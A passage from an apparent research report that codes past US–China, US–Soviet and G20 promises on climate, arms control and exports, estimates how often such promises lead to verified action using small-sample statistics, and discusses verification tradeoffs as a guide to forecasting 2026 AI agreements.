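On 8 June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to use the Montreal Protocol's institutions to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFC emissions could otherwise have grown to nearly 20% of CO2 emissions by 2050, according to The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013). The United States, Canada and Mexico had already spent four years proposing an amendment to phase down HFCs, so only China's support was new. Hart's *China’s Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (2013) presented the pledge as a change in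 China's position. In September the presidents agreed that the next step would be a formal contact group in which all the treaty's members could discuss an amendment (The White House, *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs*, 2013).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | Obama and Xi agree to phase down HFCs through the Montreal Protocol |
| September 2013 | They agree to seek a contact group |
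| November 2015 | The treaty's members set up the group in Dubai |
| October 2016 | The members adopt the Kigali Amendment in Rwanda |
| January 2019 | The amendment enters into force |
| December 2020 | The US Congress passes a law to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 |
| June 2021 | China accepts the amendment |
| January 2022 | The first American cut, of 10%, takes effect |
| October 2022 | The United States ratifies the amendment |
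| January 2024 | China's freeze on production and consumption begins |

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned HFCs in some products, but two years later a federal court struck down part of the ban because the agency had relied on a law about ozone-depleting chemicals, and HFCs do not deplete ozone. Congress then passed a new law with support from both parties and from American chemical companies, which had developed replacements and wanted to sell them. The companies had another reason to support the law, because from 2033 the amendment bars its members from trading HFCs with countries that have not joined. The amendment also requires governments to report their production and trade every year.

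The 2013 statement probably helped bring about the HFC amendment. HFC use was growing quickly, China was the largest producer, and the amendment had little chance while China opposed it. But other countries, especially India, still had to agree, and the companies would have been interested in replacements even without the two presidents.

The June promise still fails the instrument and action tests at both deadlines. The amendment entered into force less than seven months after the five-year deadline, and neither country's national limits began before 2022. A coder who read the June text as only a promise to negotiate would leave the action score blank. A 2013 forecast that the statement would lead to binding limits would have needed a deadline of about ten years to come true.

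### The targets of 2014

Obama and Xi jointly announced national climate targets in Beijing on 12 November 2014 (The White House, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*). The table compares these targets with projections based on earlier policies and with the latest figures.

| Target | Projection | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| US: greenhouse gas emissions 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | 8% below (CO2 from energy only) | 18% below in 2025 |
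| China: CO2 emissions peak around 2030 | Level off in 2035–45 with existing policies, or 2025–35 with newly announced ones | Roughly flat since 2024 |
| China: about 20% of energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 | 20% with existing policies, 26% with newly announced ones | Nearly 22% in 2025 |

The United States missed its 2025 emissions target by at least eight percentage points. In *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*, Gaffney and King (2026) estimate that emissions rose 2.4% in 2025, to 18% below the 2005 level.

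American emissions in 2025 were still 11% below the official projection. The US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Annual Energy Outlook 2014* projected 5,526 million tonnes of CO2 from energy in 2025. The 2005 level was about 6 billion tonnes, according to Fuels Market News, so the projected fall was only 8%. Actual emissions were 4,904 million tonnes, according to EIA's *What are U.S. energy-related carbon dioxide emissions by source and sector?*

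Power stations more than account for the difference. They emitted about 700 million tonnes less than projected, mainly because utilities burned far less coal, while transport emitted about 150 million tonnes more. The lower power-station emissions are hard to credit to the promise, because Obama's main policy for power stations, the Clean Power Plan, never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019. Cheap natural gas, wind and solar power replaced much of the coal anyway.

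China passed its 20% target for non-fossil energy about five years early. The share was 19.8% in 2024 (CGTN, *China speeds up green transition with clean energy gains*, 2025) and rose by about 1.9 percentage points in 2025, according to official data (GMT8 Press, *Our country's total consumption of non-fossil energy*, 2026). The government now aims for 25% by 2030 (Enerdata, *China sets 17% CO2 emissions intensity reduction target for 2030*, 2026).

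The target for peak emissions is harder to score, because only later data can show that a peak was final. Emissions rose by 2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026), then fell in the next two quarters. The war with Iran caused part of that fall by disrupting oil supplies. China is still building coal power stations at close to a record rate, although it is running them less. The peak looks likely to come in time, but it is too early to score the target as met.

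### When a target follows the trend

China could meet both targets even if its promise changed nothing. The projections for China come from *Carbon emissions in China* (Zhang, Karplus and colleagues, 2016), a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and MIT. The researchers simulated China's economy with three levels of effort: no energy or climate policy after 2010, existing policies continued, and existing policies plus those the government announced in late 2013 and early 2014. The announced policies included a plan to reduce air pollution, a pressing political problem within China.

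In the study's projections, China's emissions level off at about 12 billion tonnes in 2035–45 under existing policies, and at about 10 billion tonnes in 2025–35 under the newer ones. An earlier version of the study, *Carbon emissions in China* (Zhang, Karplus and colleagues, 2014), was published in October 2014, a month before Xi's announcement. The match between the projections and the announcement may not be a coincidence, since one of the researchers, He Jiankun, advised the Chinese government on climate policy. The White House also said at the time that it expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 because of economic reforms and air pollution plans already under way.

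The choice of baseline affects how ambitious China's promise of an emissions peak looks. In the model, emissions without any policy reached 16.5 billion tonnes in 2030 and kept rising, so promising a peak would seem a huge concession. But the promise required almost nothing beyond the policies China had already announced. Those policies are the better baseline for judging the promise because they came before it.

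The work was still substantial. The White House estimated that China would need 800–1,000 gigawatts of new non-fossil generating capacity to reach 20%, close to the total capacity of all American power stations. The promise also had effects that a comparison with projections would not capture. It helped bring about the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which nearly every country sets a climate target, and it may have made it harder for coal-producing provinces to get the policies reversed.

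Xi's promise also set a date for the peak without limiting how high it could be. The Global Carbon Project's figures imply that China will emit about 12.2 billion tonnes in 2026. Even without cement production, which the model left out, that is well above the 10 billion tonnes projected with the newer policies. So China is on course to keep its promise despite emitting more than projected, while the United States broke its promise despite emitting less than the official projection.

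China has done less well when existing trends were not enough to meet a target. Its five-year plan for 2021–25 called for an 18% cut in carbon intensity, the amount of CO2 emitted per unit of economic output. The actual cut was 12%, according to Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months*. This report does not count that target because it was domestic rather than a promise to a rival.

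### Glasgow and Sunnylands

Climate envoys John Kerry of the United States and Xie Zhenhua of China made the next two agreements. In a declaration in Glasgow on 10 November 2021, they agreed to set up a working group on climate action, and China said it would draw up a national plan on methane, a greenhouse gas. Neither president announced the declaration, so both promises are near-class cases.

China suspended climate talks with the United States and cut off military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The working group promised at Glasgow had still not started work two years later. China published its methane plan on 7 November 2023, three days before the two-year mark, so that promise counts as kept, although the plan set no overall target for cutting methane.

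The envoys then issued the Sunnylands statement on 14 November 2023, a day before Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside. Because both presidents welcomed their envoys' work, the main count includes the statement as an uncertain case. The statement repeated the promise to start the working group, which met in Washington in May 2024 and in Beijing that September.

The two governments also said their 2035 climate targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. The United States submitted such a target in December 2024, and China did so in November 2025. China's target is to cut emissions by 7–10% from their peak, which was still unknown when Xi announced the target, according to HuffPost's *China's CO2 Emissions Haven't Risen For 18 Months, Analysis Finds*. A higher peak would make the target easier to meet.

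### Changes of president

Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, a month after the Biden administration had submitted the 2035 target. The country had left once before under Trump, in November 2020, and rejoined under Biden three months later. The second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Kirton and colleagues note that Trump also withdrew the United States from many of the climate commitments made at G20 summits during his first term. The US–China working group is not known to have met since he returned to office.

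Elections change climate promises much faster than they change emissions. Gaffney and King found that US emissions rose in 2025 mostly because of a cold winter and expensive gas, and that the new administration's policies had little effect. But they now project that emissions in 2035 will be 26–35% below the 2005 level, compared with 38–56% in their projection a year earlier. The projected cut shrank largely because Congress changed energy tax credits and the administration repealed climate rules.

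Trump's return has also made American emissions harder to verify. The EPA would normally publish the official figures for 2025 in spring 2027, but it released its 2023 inventory only after a freedom of information request, and Gaffney and King think it may not publish another under this administration. Outside analysts can still estimate emissions, but they use EPA data too, and their estimates are less accurate without it.

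Two of the joint projects survived Trump's first term. Trump signed the 2020 law on HFCs, and a US–China clean energy research centre kept working under an extension for 2016–20 that Obama and Xi had agreed in 2014. The HFC law is still in force, though in 2025 the EPA proposed delaying some of the related restrictions on new equipment.

### Coded climate promises

All the promises are statements of intent and are scored the same way as the earlier ones. The 2014 targets pass the instrument test because both countries submitted them to the United Nations and the Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, eight days before the two-year mark.

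| Promise | Count | Follow-up | Instrument | Action | Verification | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20: phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies (2009) | Main? | – | – | E, N? | N, N | Global subsidies passed $1 trillion in 2022 |
| US and China: phase down HFCs through the Montreal Protocol (June 2013) | Main | – | N, N | N?, N? | N, N | Amendment in force in 2019; national limits from 2022 and 2024 |
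| US and China: contact group on HFCs (September 2013) | Main | N, Y | – | – | N, Y | Led to the Kigali Amendment |
| US: cut emissions 26–28% by 2025 (2014) | Main | – | Y, Y | E, E | E, E | Missed, with an 18% cut |
| China: CO2 emissions peak around 2030 (2014) | Main | – | Y, Y | E, E | E, E | Roughly flat since 2024 |
| China: about 20% non-fossil energy by 2030 (2014) | Main | – | Y, Y | E, E | E, E | Passed 20% in 2025 |
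| US and China: extend joint clean energy research (2014) | Main | – | Y, Y | Y, Y | Y, Y | Continued under Trump |
| US and China: climate working group (2021) | Near-class | N, Y | – | – | N, Y | Met in 2024 |
| China: national methane plan (2021) | Near-class | – | Y, Y | Y, Y | Y, Y | No overall target for cuts |
| US and China: start the working group (2023) | Main? | Y, E | – | – | Y, E | No known meeting since January 2025 |
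| US and China: 2035 targets for all greenhouse gases (2023) | Main? | – | – | Y, E | Y, E | US left the Paris Agreement in 2026 |

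## Turning the cases into a base rate

The case histories contain 55 coded promises. The main count excludes eight near-class cases and the American decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China, which is too recent to score. Of the remaining 46 promises, 13 are signed texts and 33 are statements of intent.

Pooling the cases required a few choices. The table of communication channels gave each promise a single pair of scores, so here every channel that opened also passes the instrument test. The Joint Data Exchange Center never opened but keeps its pass on that test. It counts as a statement of intent because its time is measured from the 1998 announcement. The Incidents at Sea agreement and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers count as signed texts. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty counts as one signed text (the 150-kiloton limit) and two statements of intent (the promises to negotiate).

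The denominators in the table vary because some tests don't apply to some promises and some deadlines haven't arrived.

| Test | Signed texts, two years | Signed texts, five years | Statements, two years | Statements, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | None eligible | None eligible | 8 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| Instrument | 6 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Action | 5 of 5 | 8 of 9 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
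| Verification | 7 of 12 | 9 of 13 | 18 of 30 | 17 of 27 |
| Action and verification | 5 of 5 | 7 of 9 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The bottom row shows how many of the promises with an action score passed both the action and verification tests. This combination, "verified action" for short, is the closest match for a forecast of verifiable action. All the 2026 AI promises are statements of intent, and the five-year rate of verified action for such statements is 11 of 20, or 55%.

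The verification row alone makes statements look better than they are. Six of the 17 passes at five years are promises to hold talks, which pass because both sides attended.

The action rate for statements is slightly lower at five years than at two because the set of cases changes, not because governments went back on promises they had kept at first. The 2023 promise on climate targets drops out because it is less than five years old, and the G20's promise on fuel subsidies is added as a failure.

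Statements pass the instrument test more often than signed texts do. Treaties usually need a parliament's approval, while most of the statements needed only a regulation, an executive order or a new telephone line.

Five years is too short to judge some promises. If coders instead used the final outcome wherever there is one, they would count 10 of the 13 signed texts (77%) and 17 of the 24 statements (71%) as carried out. The rate for statements hardly changes, because late successes, such as the phase-down of HFCs, roughly balance late failures, such as the missed American emissions target.

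Disputed scores matter more, because the five-year action rate for statements would be 12 of 20 if they all went against the governments and 16 of 20 if they all went in their favour. Verified action stays at 11 of 20 either way, since none of the disputed promises had agreed checks. A coder who thinks Argentina and Brazil had stopped being rivals by 1990 would exclude that case and get 10 of 19. Verified action varies more for signed texts, from five to eight of the nine.

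Restoring the eight near-class cases gives these figures:

| Test | Signed texts, two years | Signed texts, five years | Statements, two years | Statements, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | None eligible | None eligible | 8 of 12 | 10 of 10 |
| Instrument | 7 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Action | 6 of 7 | 9 of 11 | 18 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Verification | 8 of 14 | 10 of 15 | 20 of 36 | 20 of 33 |
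| Action and verification | 6 of 7 | 8 of 11 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

Including ministers' promises, which the main count leaves out, lowers most rates a little, mainly because of China's missile pledges. The rate of verified action for statements falls from 55% to 52%, so leaving these promises out makes little difference.

### Estimating a rate from a few cases

Of the promises to hold talks, all nine with a five-year score passed the follow-up test, but this doesn't show that such talks are certain to happen. The usual textbook margin of error for a percentage would imply that they are, because it is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the observed rate. With nine successes in nine cases, the estimate is 100% and the margin of error is zero.

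The method is also unreliable in less extreme cases. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the method's 95% intervals contain the true rate. With a true rate of 50% and 12 cases, the intervals contain it only 85% of the time. More cases don't reliably help, since the figure is 95% with 17 cases but 92% with 40.

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives, which give very similar results. One of them, the Jeffreys interval, starts from a weak assumption about the rate before any cases come in, called a prior. In effect, this prior adds half a success and half a failure to the data. With *k* successes in *n* cases, the average estimate is

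(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1).

Three successes in ten cases therefore give 3.5/11, or 32%, instead of 30%. The prior also produces a probability distribution over possible rates, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. For three in ten, the interval runs from 9% to 61%, which rules out a rate of 80% but leaves a wide range of rates possible.

The same method gives the following estimates for the main count at five years, with 95% intervals in brackets.

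| Test | Signed texts | Statements of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | None eligible | 95% (76–100%) |
| Instrument | 61% (35–84%) | 76% (55–92%) |
| Action | 85% (59–99%) | 69% (48–86%) |
| Verification | 68% (42–89%) | 63% (44–79%) |
| Action and verification | 75% (46–95%) | 55% (34–75%) |

Signed texts have a higher rate of verified action than statements, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. For statements, the data fit a true rate of one in three about as well as a rate of three in four.

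### Promises from the same summit

These intervals assume that each promise was kept or broken independently of the others, which is clearly wrong. In 2025, for example, Washington and Beijing each suspended export controls on condition that the other did the same, so the two promises would probably have failed together.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they study patients from the same clinics, because those patients tend to resemble each other. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, describe the extreme case in which all the patients in a clinic are identical. Examining a second patient would then add nothing, and the effective sample size would be the number of clinics. Ignoring the resemblance makes intervals too narrow.

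The standard correction divides the number of cases by a "design effect", for which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula. The effective number of cases is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, the cases are independent and nothing changes. If ρ is 1, only the number of clusters counts. Thirty promises made three at a time, with a ρ of 0.5, carry as much information as 15 independent ones.

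Nobody has measured ρ for summit promises. In the diabetes study, the median across 112 measurements was about 0.02 and the highest was 0.29. In education, most values lie between 0 and 0.20. The outcomes of promises from one summit are probably more strongly correlated, since they depend on the same two leaders and the same relationship. For example, the talks on nuclear stability and ransomware that Biden and Putin agreed to in 2021 both ended after Russia invaded Ukraine. But the US–China cybercrime hotline opened even though China probably broke its promise on commercial theft from the same summit. A ρ of 0.5 therefore seems cautious.

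The 20 statements with a five-year action score come from 16 separate meetings or announcements, an average of 1.25 statements per event. With a ρ of 0.5, they count as about 18 independent cases. The largest cluster, the 1997 Washington summit, has three statements. Researchers who want a conservative estimate use the largest cluster size instead of the average, which here cuts the effective number of cases to 10. The estimate for verified action stays at 55%, but its interval widens from 34–75% to 26–81%.

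Even this may be too generous, because promises between the same states also resemble each other across summits. Eleven of the 20 are between the United States and China, and five are between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. If each pair or group of states is a cluster, with a ρ of only 0.2, the 20 promises carry as much information as about 7 independent ones using the largest cluster size in the formula, or 13 using the average. Adding more promises from the same few relationships would narrow the interval only slowly.

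### How much one domain says about another

The rate of verified action varies widely by domain. Governments took verified action on all four statements about exports but on only two of the six about weapons. A forecaster assessing a new export promise could use the export rate, the rate across all domains, or a rate between the two.

A tutorial for the statistics program Stan illustrates these options with data on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times by early in the 1970 season. Complete pooling assumes that all the players are equally good, which puts everyone's chance of a hit at about 27%. Without pooling, each player's own record is the estimate, so Roberto Clemente gets 40% and Max Alvis 16%. Partial pooling assumes that the players differ but belong to one population, and pulls each estimate towards the average. Over the rest of the season, Clemente got a hit 35% of the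 time and Alvis 20%, both closer to the average than before, which suggests why partial pooling is sensible.

How far we pull each domain's rate toward the overall rate should depend on how much the domains really differ. A full model would estimate this from the data, but five domains with three to six cases each are too little data for a reliable estimate. The table below instead assumes that the overall rate counts as ten extra cases in each domain, 5.5 of them successful.

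| Domain | Verified action at five years | Without pooling | With partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2 of 6 | 33% | 47% |
| Communication channels | 3 of 4 | 75% | 61% |
| Exports | 4 of 4 | 100% | 68% |
| Cyber operations | 1 of 3 | 33% | 50% |
| Climate and clean technology | 1 of 3 | 33% | 50% |

The single cyber success is a hotline, so a coder could classify it under channels instead. The estimates also depend on how much weight the overall rate gets. If it counted as four extra cases instead of ten, the export estimate would be 78%. The more a forecaster expects governments to behave differently on exports than on weapons, the smaller that weight should be.

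### Promises that nobody remembers

Wider intervals and pooling don't correct for missing cases. The count includes only promises that someone wrote about, and people may write more about promises that governments kept. Suppose a researcher finds 30 promises, of which governments kept 12, for a rate of 40%. If governments also failed to keep 15 promises that nobody wrote about, the true rate is 12 of 45, or 27%.

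The 55% rate is just as sensitive to forgotten failures. Adding five would reduce it to 44% (11 of 25), and adding ten would reduce it to 37% (11 of 30).

Forgotten failures are probably more common among statements of intent than among treaties, because historians notice when a signed treaty fails. Masters and Baumgartner's timeline in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control* (Council on Foreign Relations) includes SALT II, START II and the data-sharing centre that never opened. A line in a communiqué about exploring cooperation is much less likely to appear in such a timeline, whether or not anything came of it.

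The count also leaves out successes. FAS's *Arms Control Agreements* lists an agreement to notify the other side of ballistic missile launches, and the two governments still send these notices. It also lists the 2002 Moscow Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, that treaty entered into force in June 2003, and both countries reduced their deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Both agreements are signed texts, so including them would not change the rate for statements.

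A better method is to choose the documents before looking at outcomes. A researcher could take every joint statement and pair of official summaries from, say, all US–Soviet, US–Russian and US–Chinese summits since 1972, extract each promise that meets the entry rules, and only then check whether it was carried out. The cyber part of the September 2015 summit comes close to this. Of its five promises, three succeeded, one probably failed, and one was too vague to score.

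The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has built a list of this kind for trade. GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2014) identifies 298 commitments that China made in two annual dialogues, 184 from one since 2004 and 114 from the other since 2007. GAO used the official fact sheets, so the list includes dull and forgotten commitments as well as famous ones. Many of the commitments don't concern technology, and they would be near-class cases at best because ministers and vice-premiers led the dialogues. But the same procedure would work equally well for leaders' promises.

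GAO's experience also shows how hard the second step would be. Only about one commitment in six had a deadline. GAO checked ten commitments on software against the government's published reports and could not clearly establish what had happened to most of them. Officials told GAO that no single document tracked the results, and that a new law is easier to check than a promise to continue an existing policy.

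Coders would therefore need a fifth score, "unclear", and would have to report the rate twice, counting the unclear cases first as broken and then as kept. Suppose governments kept eight of the 20 promises on a fixed list and broke six, and the other six are unclear. The true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Leaving out the unclear cases would give 57%, but that assumes governments kept those promises as often as the others, which is doubtful if broken promises leave less evidence.

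A complete list might even raise the rate, because it would include many promises that require nothing new. China IPR's *Regifting, Signaling, and Implementation* (2026), by a participant in the 2016 trade talks, compares China's intellectual property commitments in three official documents. It calls commitments that formalise an existing practice "regifting". For example, Chinese courts could already order companies to stop using stolen trade secrets before China promised this in its 2020 trade agreement with the United States. A coder would have to record that promise as kept.

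Repeated promises are similarly hard to count. China promised in May 2010, December 2010 and May 2012 to submit a better offer to join an international agreement on government purchasing. It submitted all three offers, but by early 2014 it still had not joined. That makes three successes if each offer counts separately, but none if the test is whether China joined. GAO treats repeated commitments as separate. Doing the same for leaders would add a failure to the main count, because Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to open the data-sharing centre that Clinton and Yeltsin had announced in 1998.

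Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, has begun part of this work for recent export promises. It is collecting the commitments the United States and China have made in their talks since May 2025, along with every official act that explicitly carries them out. For older summits, someone would have to compile the list from the documents. Until that is done, a forecaster who suspects a handful of forgotten failures should start closer to 45% than to 55%. A starting rate in that range would also be below the G20's 54% rate of full compliance, which is a rough upper limit for promises between rivals.

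### The reference class problem

Every promise belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different rate, so the probability that a promise will be kept can change with how one classifies it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many regard it as a flaw, perhaps a fatal one, in the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main rival theories have versions of the same problem, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling the forecast a personal judgement.

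The coded promises show how large the effect can be. The rows below cover statements of intent in the main count, scored at five years.

| Reference class | Action | Verified action |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 14 of 20 (70%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| United States and China only | 9 of 11 (82%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Since 1991 only | 12 of 18 (67%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Communication channels only | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
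| Conduct of military or intelligence services only | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The US–China rate is high partly because of what the two countries promised. Five of the eight successes were promises made at the 1997 and 2025 summits to change export rules or open a telephone line. The bottom row contains the nuclear withdrawals of 1991–92, the two detargeting pledges and the two pledges against commercial hacking.

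Restricting the class to promises since 1991 barely changes the rate for statements, but it leaves no signed texts with a five-year action score, because all nine date from 1990 or earlier. The count includes four texts signed since then, all with long deadlines, and governments eventually carried out two of them, START I and New START. The rate of eight in nine therefore comes entirely from texts signed during the Cold War and its last months.

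The AI promises of 2026 fit several rows. The incident channel is both a US–China promise, a class with a 73% rate of verified action, and a communication channel, a class with an 80% rate. The human-control pledge is also a US–China promise, but it concerns the conduct of armed forces, where the rate is 0%. The data don't show which rate is correct. A narrower class usually resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer promises, and no past promise matches the new case exactly.

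Better statistics are only a partial solution. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can minimize the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but accepts that they can't solve it for a single case. A forecaster with three AI promises is much closer to the single case than to a hospital that predicts outcomes for thousands of patients.

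Partial pooling is a reasonable compromise when a small class's extreme rate is probably due to luck. With the same weight of ten extra cases, it turns four successes out of five for communication channels into an estimate of 63%. The method works badly for military and intelligence conduct, where it would raise zero out of five to 37%. Those five promises failed verification because the governments never agreed on an adequate way to check them, and a sixth promise without agreed checks would fail for the same reason.

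## What makes implementation more or less likely

Rivals often refuse to let each other check whether they are keeping a promise, because inspections can also reveal military weaknesses. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models when rivals can agree on a check despite this risk. The tradeoff between checking a promise and exposing weaknesses is the best-supported reason for moving a forecast away from the average. The evidence that legal form or changes of leader affect implementation is weaker.

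### How much an inspector may see

In the model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. (The results are similar when both can arm.) Without a deal, the first state arms because new weapons would win it concessions. The second puts up with this, arms in response or attacks. Arming and war are expensive, so both states would do better with a deal in which the first doesn't arm and the second gives it better terms in return.

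The deal lasts only if secret arming doesn't pay. Let *a* be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *q* the chance that the watcher notices a programme that has not yet succeeded. Either event ends the deal, because new weapons soon become obvious, and the cheater then loses up to *S*, the total value of having a deal. Success leaves the cheater better off by *G* than it would be with no deal, and the programme costs *c*. Ignoring the small discount for waiting one period, a lasting deal requires

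[*a* + *q*(1 − *a*)] *S* ≥ *aG* − *c*.

With invented values of 0.1 for *a*, 2 for *S*, 11 for *G* and 0.1 for *c*, the watcher needs at least a 44% chance of noticing a violation in each period. The other side has to admit inspectors only if the watcher's satellites and spies can't reach that level on their own.

Giving inspectors more access raises the chance that they notice cheating, but it also shows the inspecting state where the other state is weak. With enough access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting those weaknesses than by keeping the deal. If that point comes when the chance of noticing cheating reaches 60%, any level of access that gives a chance between 44% and 60% suits both sides. If it comes at 40%, no level of access works, and the two states make no deal even though both would benefit from one.

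In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, inspectors could go anywhere, and some deal would always be possible however tempting it was to cheat. A state that refuses inspectors may be protecting other secrets, so its refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was backing plots against him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons.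 Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and avoided the 2003 war. That is a little too confident, because Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. They could miss small excesses, such as the overweight Japanese cruiser, but the British Admiralty expected to hear of large ones. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have helped, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain didn't want them to see how low its military stocks had fallen, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out,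 it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes redesign an inspection until both sides accept it. American negotiators first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections at their own plants. The final system gave inspectors much less access. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, deciding that their generals had opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets.

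Coe and Vaynman chose these cases rather than sampling them at random, although the arms races involved account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The model also explains which agreements governments make, but not whether they keep them. It still helps judge statements of intent, because leaders usually make them before anyone has negotiated the checks. If adequate checks would expose a great deal, the promise will probably stall before it leads to verified action.

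### Technologies that are hard to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and businesses use them. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study covers 29 episodes. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

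| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Agreements in both episodes: early space technology and long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements in three of six: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology |
| **Many uses** | Agreements in many of 16, with restricted inspections or none, including warships and aircraft | Agreement in one of five: modern biotechnology, without effective verification |

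The four failures in the bottom right-hand box are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and space technology after 1970. Space technology had started in the best box. In the 1960s American analysts were confident they could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to suggest how the Soviet Union could confirm that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Worsening relations don't fully explain the first failure, because the two countries signed SALT II during the same period.

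By contrast, limits on long-range missiles became easier to verify. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two countries agreed on SALT I, which had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which could count launchers reliably. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the missiles themselves. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for weapons and spacecraft, but it later put its missiles in underground silos that looked nothing like space launch pads. Both changes probably helped. A freeze in 1964 would also have locked in an American lead, which gave the Soviet Union another reason to refuse.

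Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to share the problems of cyber weapons. Military and civilian systems can look identical from outside, and access to their inner workings could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. They are extrapolating, because AI is not one of the 24 technologies they studied, and they may be wrong if new verification methods make close access unnecessary. They suggest that governments limit how they use such technologies instead of which ones they own, and accept that violations will be discovered only after the damage is done. The human-control pledge fits that advice, but a violation might stay hidden even after a strike, because outsiders would not see who or what had ordered it.

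The two studies share an author and several cases, so they don't independently confirm each other. A forecaster still has good reason to lower the estimate for a promise that needs inspectors to look closely at a widely used technology, though this argument doesn't apply to a telephone line.

### Treaties last longer if they take effect

American presidents can conclude an international agreement as a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or as a congressional-executive agreement, which needs a simple majority in both houses of Congress. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) studied 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 using survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Treaties lasted longer than congressional-executive agreements.

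In this analysis an agreement "dies" when it drops off the US government's list of treaties in force. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many agreements are supposed to end. For example, between 1957 and 1967 the United States signed four agreements to supply Taiwan with food and other farm goods, changing the goods and amounts each time. Each agreement ended, but the cooperation continued. Nyarko allowed for differences in subject, partner country and president, but not for how long the parties intended each agreement to last. That matters because executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have an end date among the 76 American agreements Koremenos examined.

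Koremenos also argues that an end date can make a promise more credible when the future is hard to predict. In 1962, coffee exporters agreed on quotas for a limited period. African producers who expected to expand would not have accepted permanent quotas, and later agreements adjusted the shares, with Brazil's falling from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983. The same reasoning probably applies to AI, where few governments could sensibly promise to keep to a fixed technical limit for 20 years, so a short term is a poor reason to lower a forecast that an agreement will be carried out.

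Nyarko's data cover only agreements that took effect, so they exclude treaties like START II and can't show how often signed treaties fail to take effect. Of the 13 signed texts in the coded cases, two took effect on signature. The other 11 needed some later approval, and only six of those took effect within five years. The need for ratification should therefore lower the estimate for the instrument test, even if treaties are more durable once in force.

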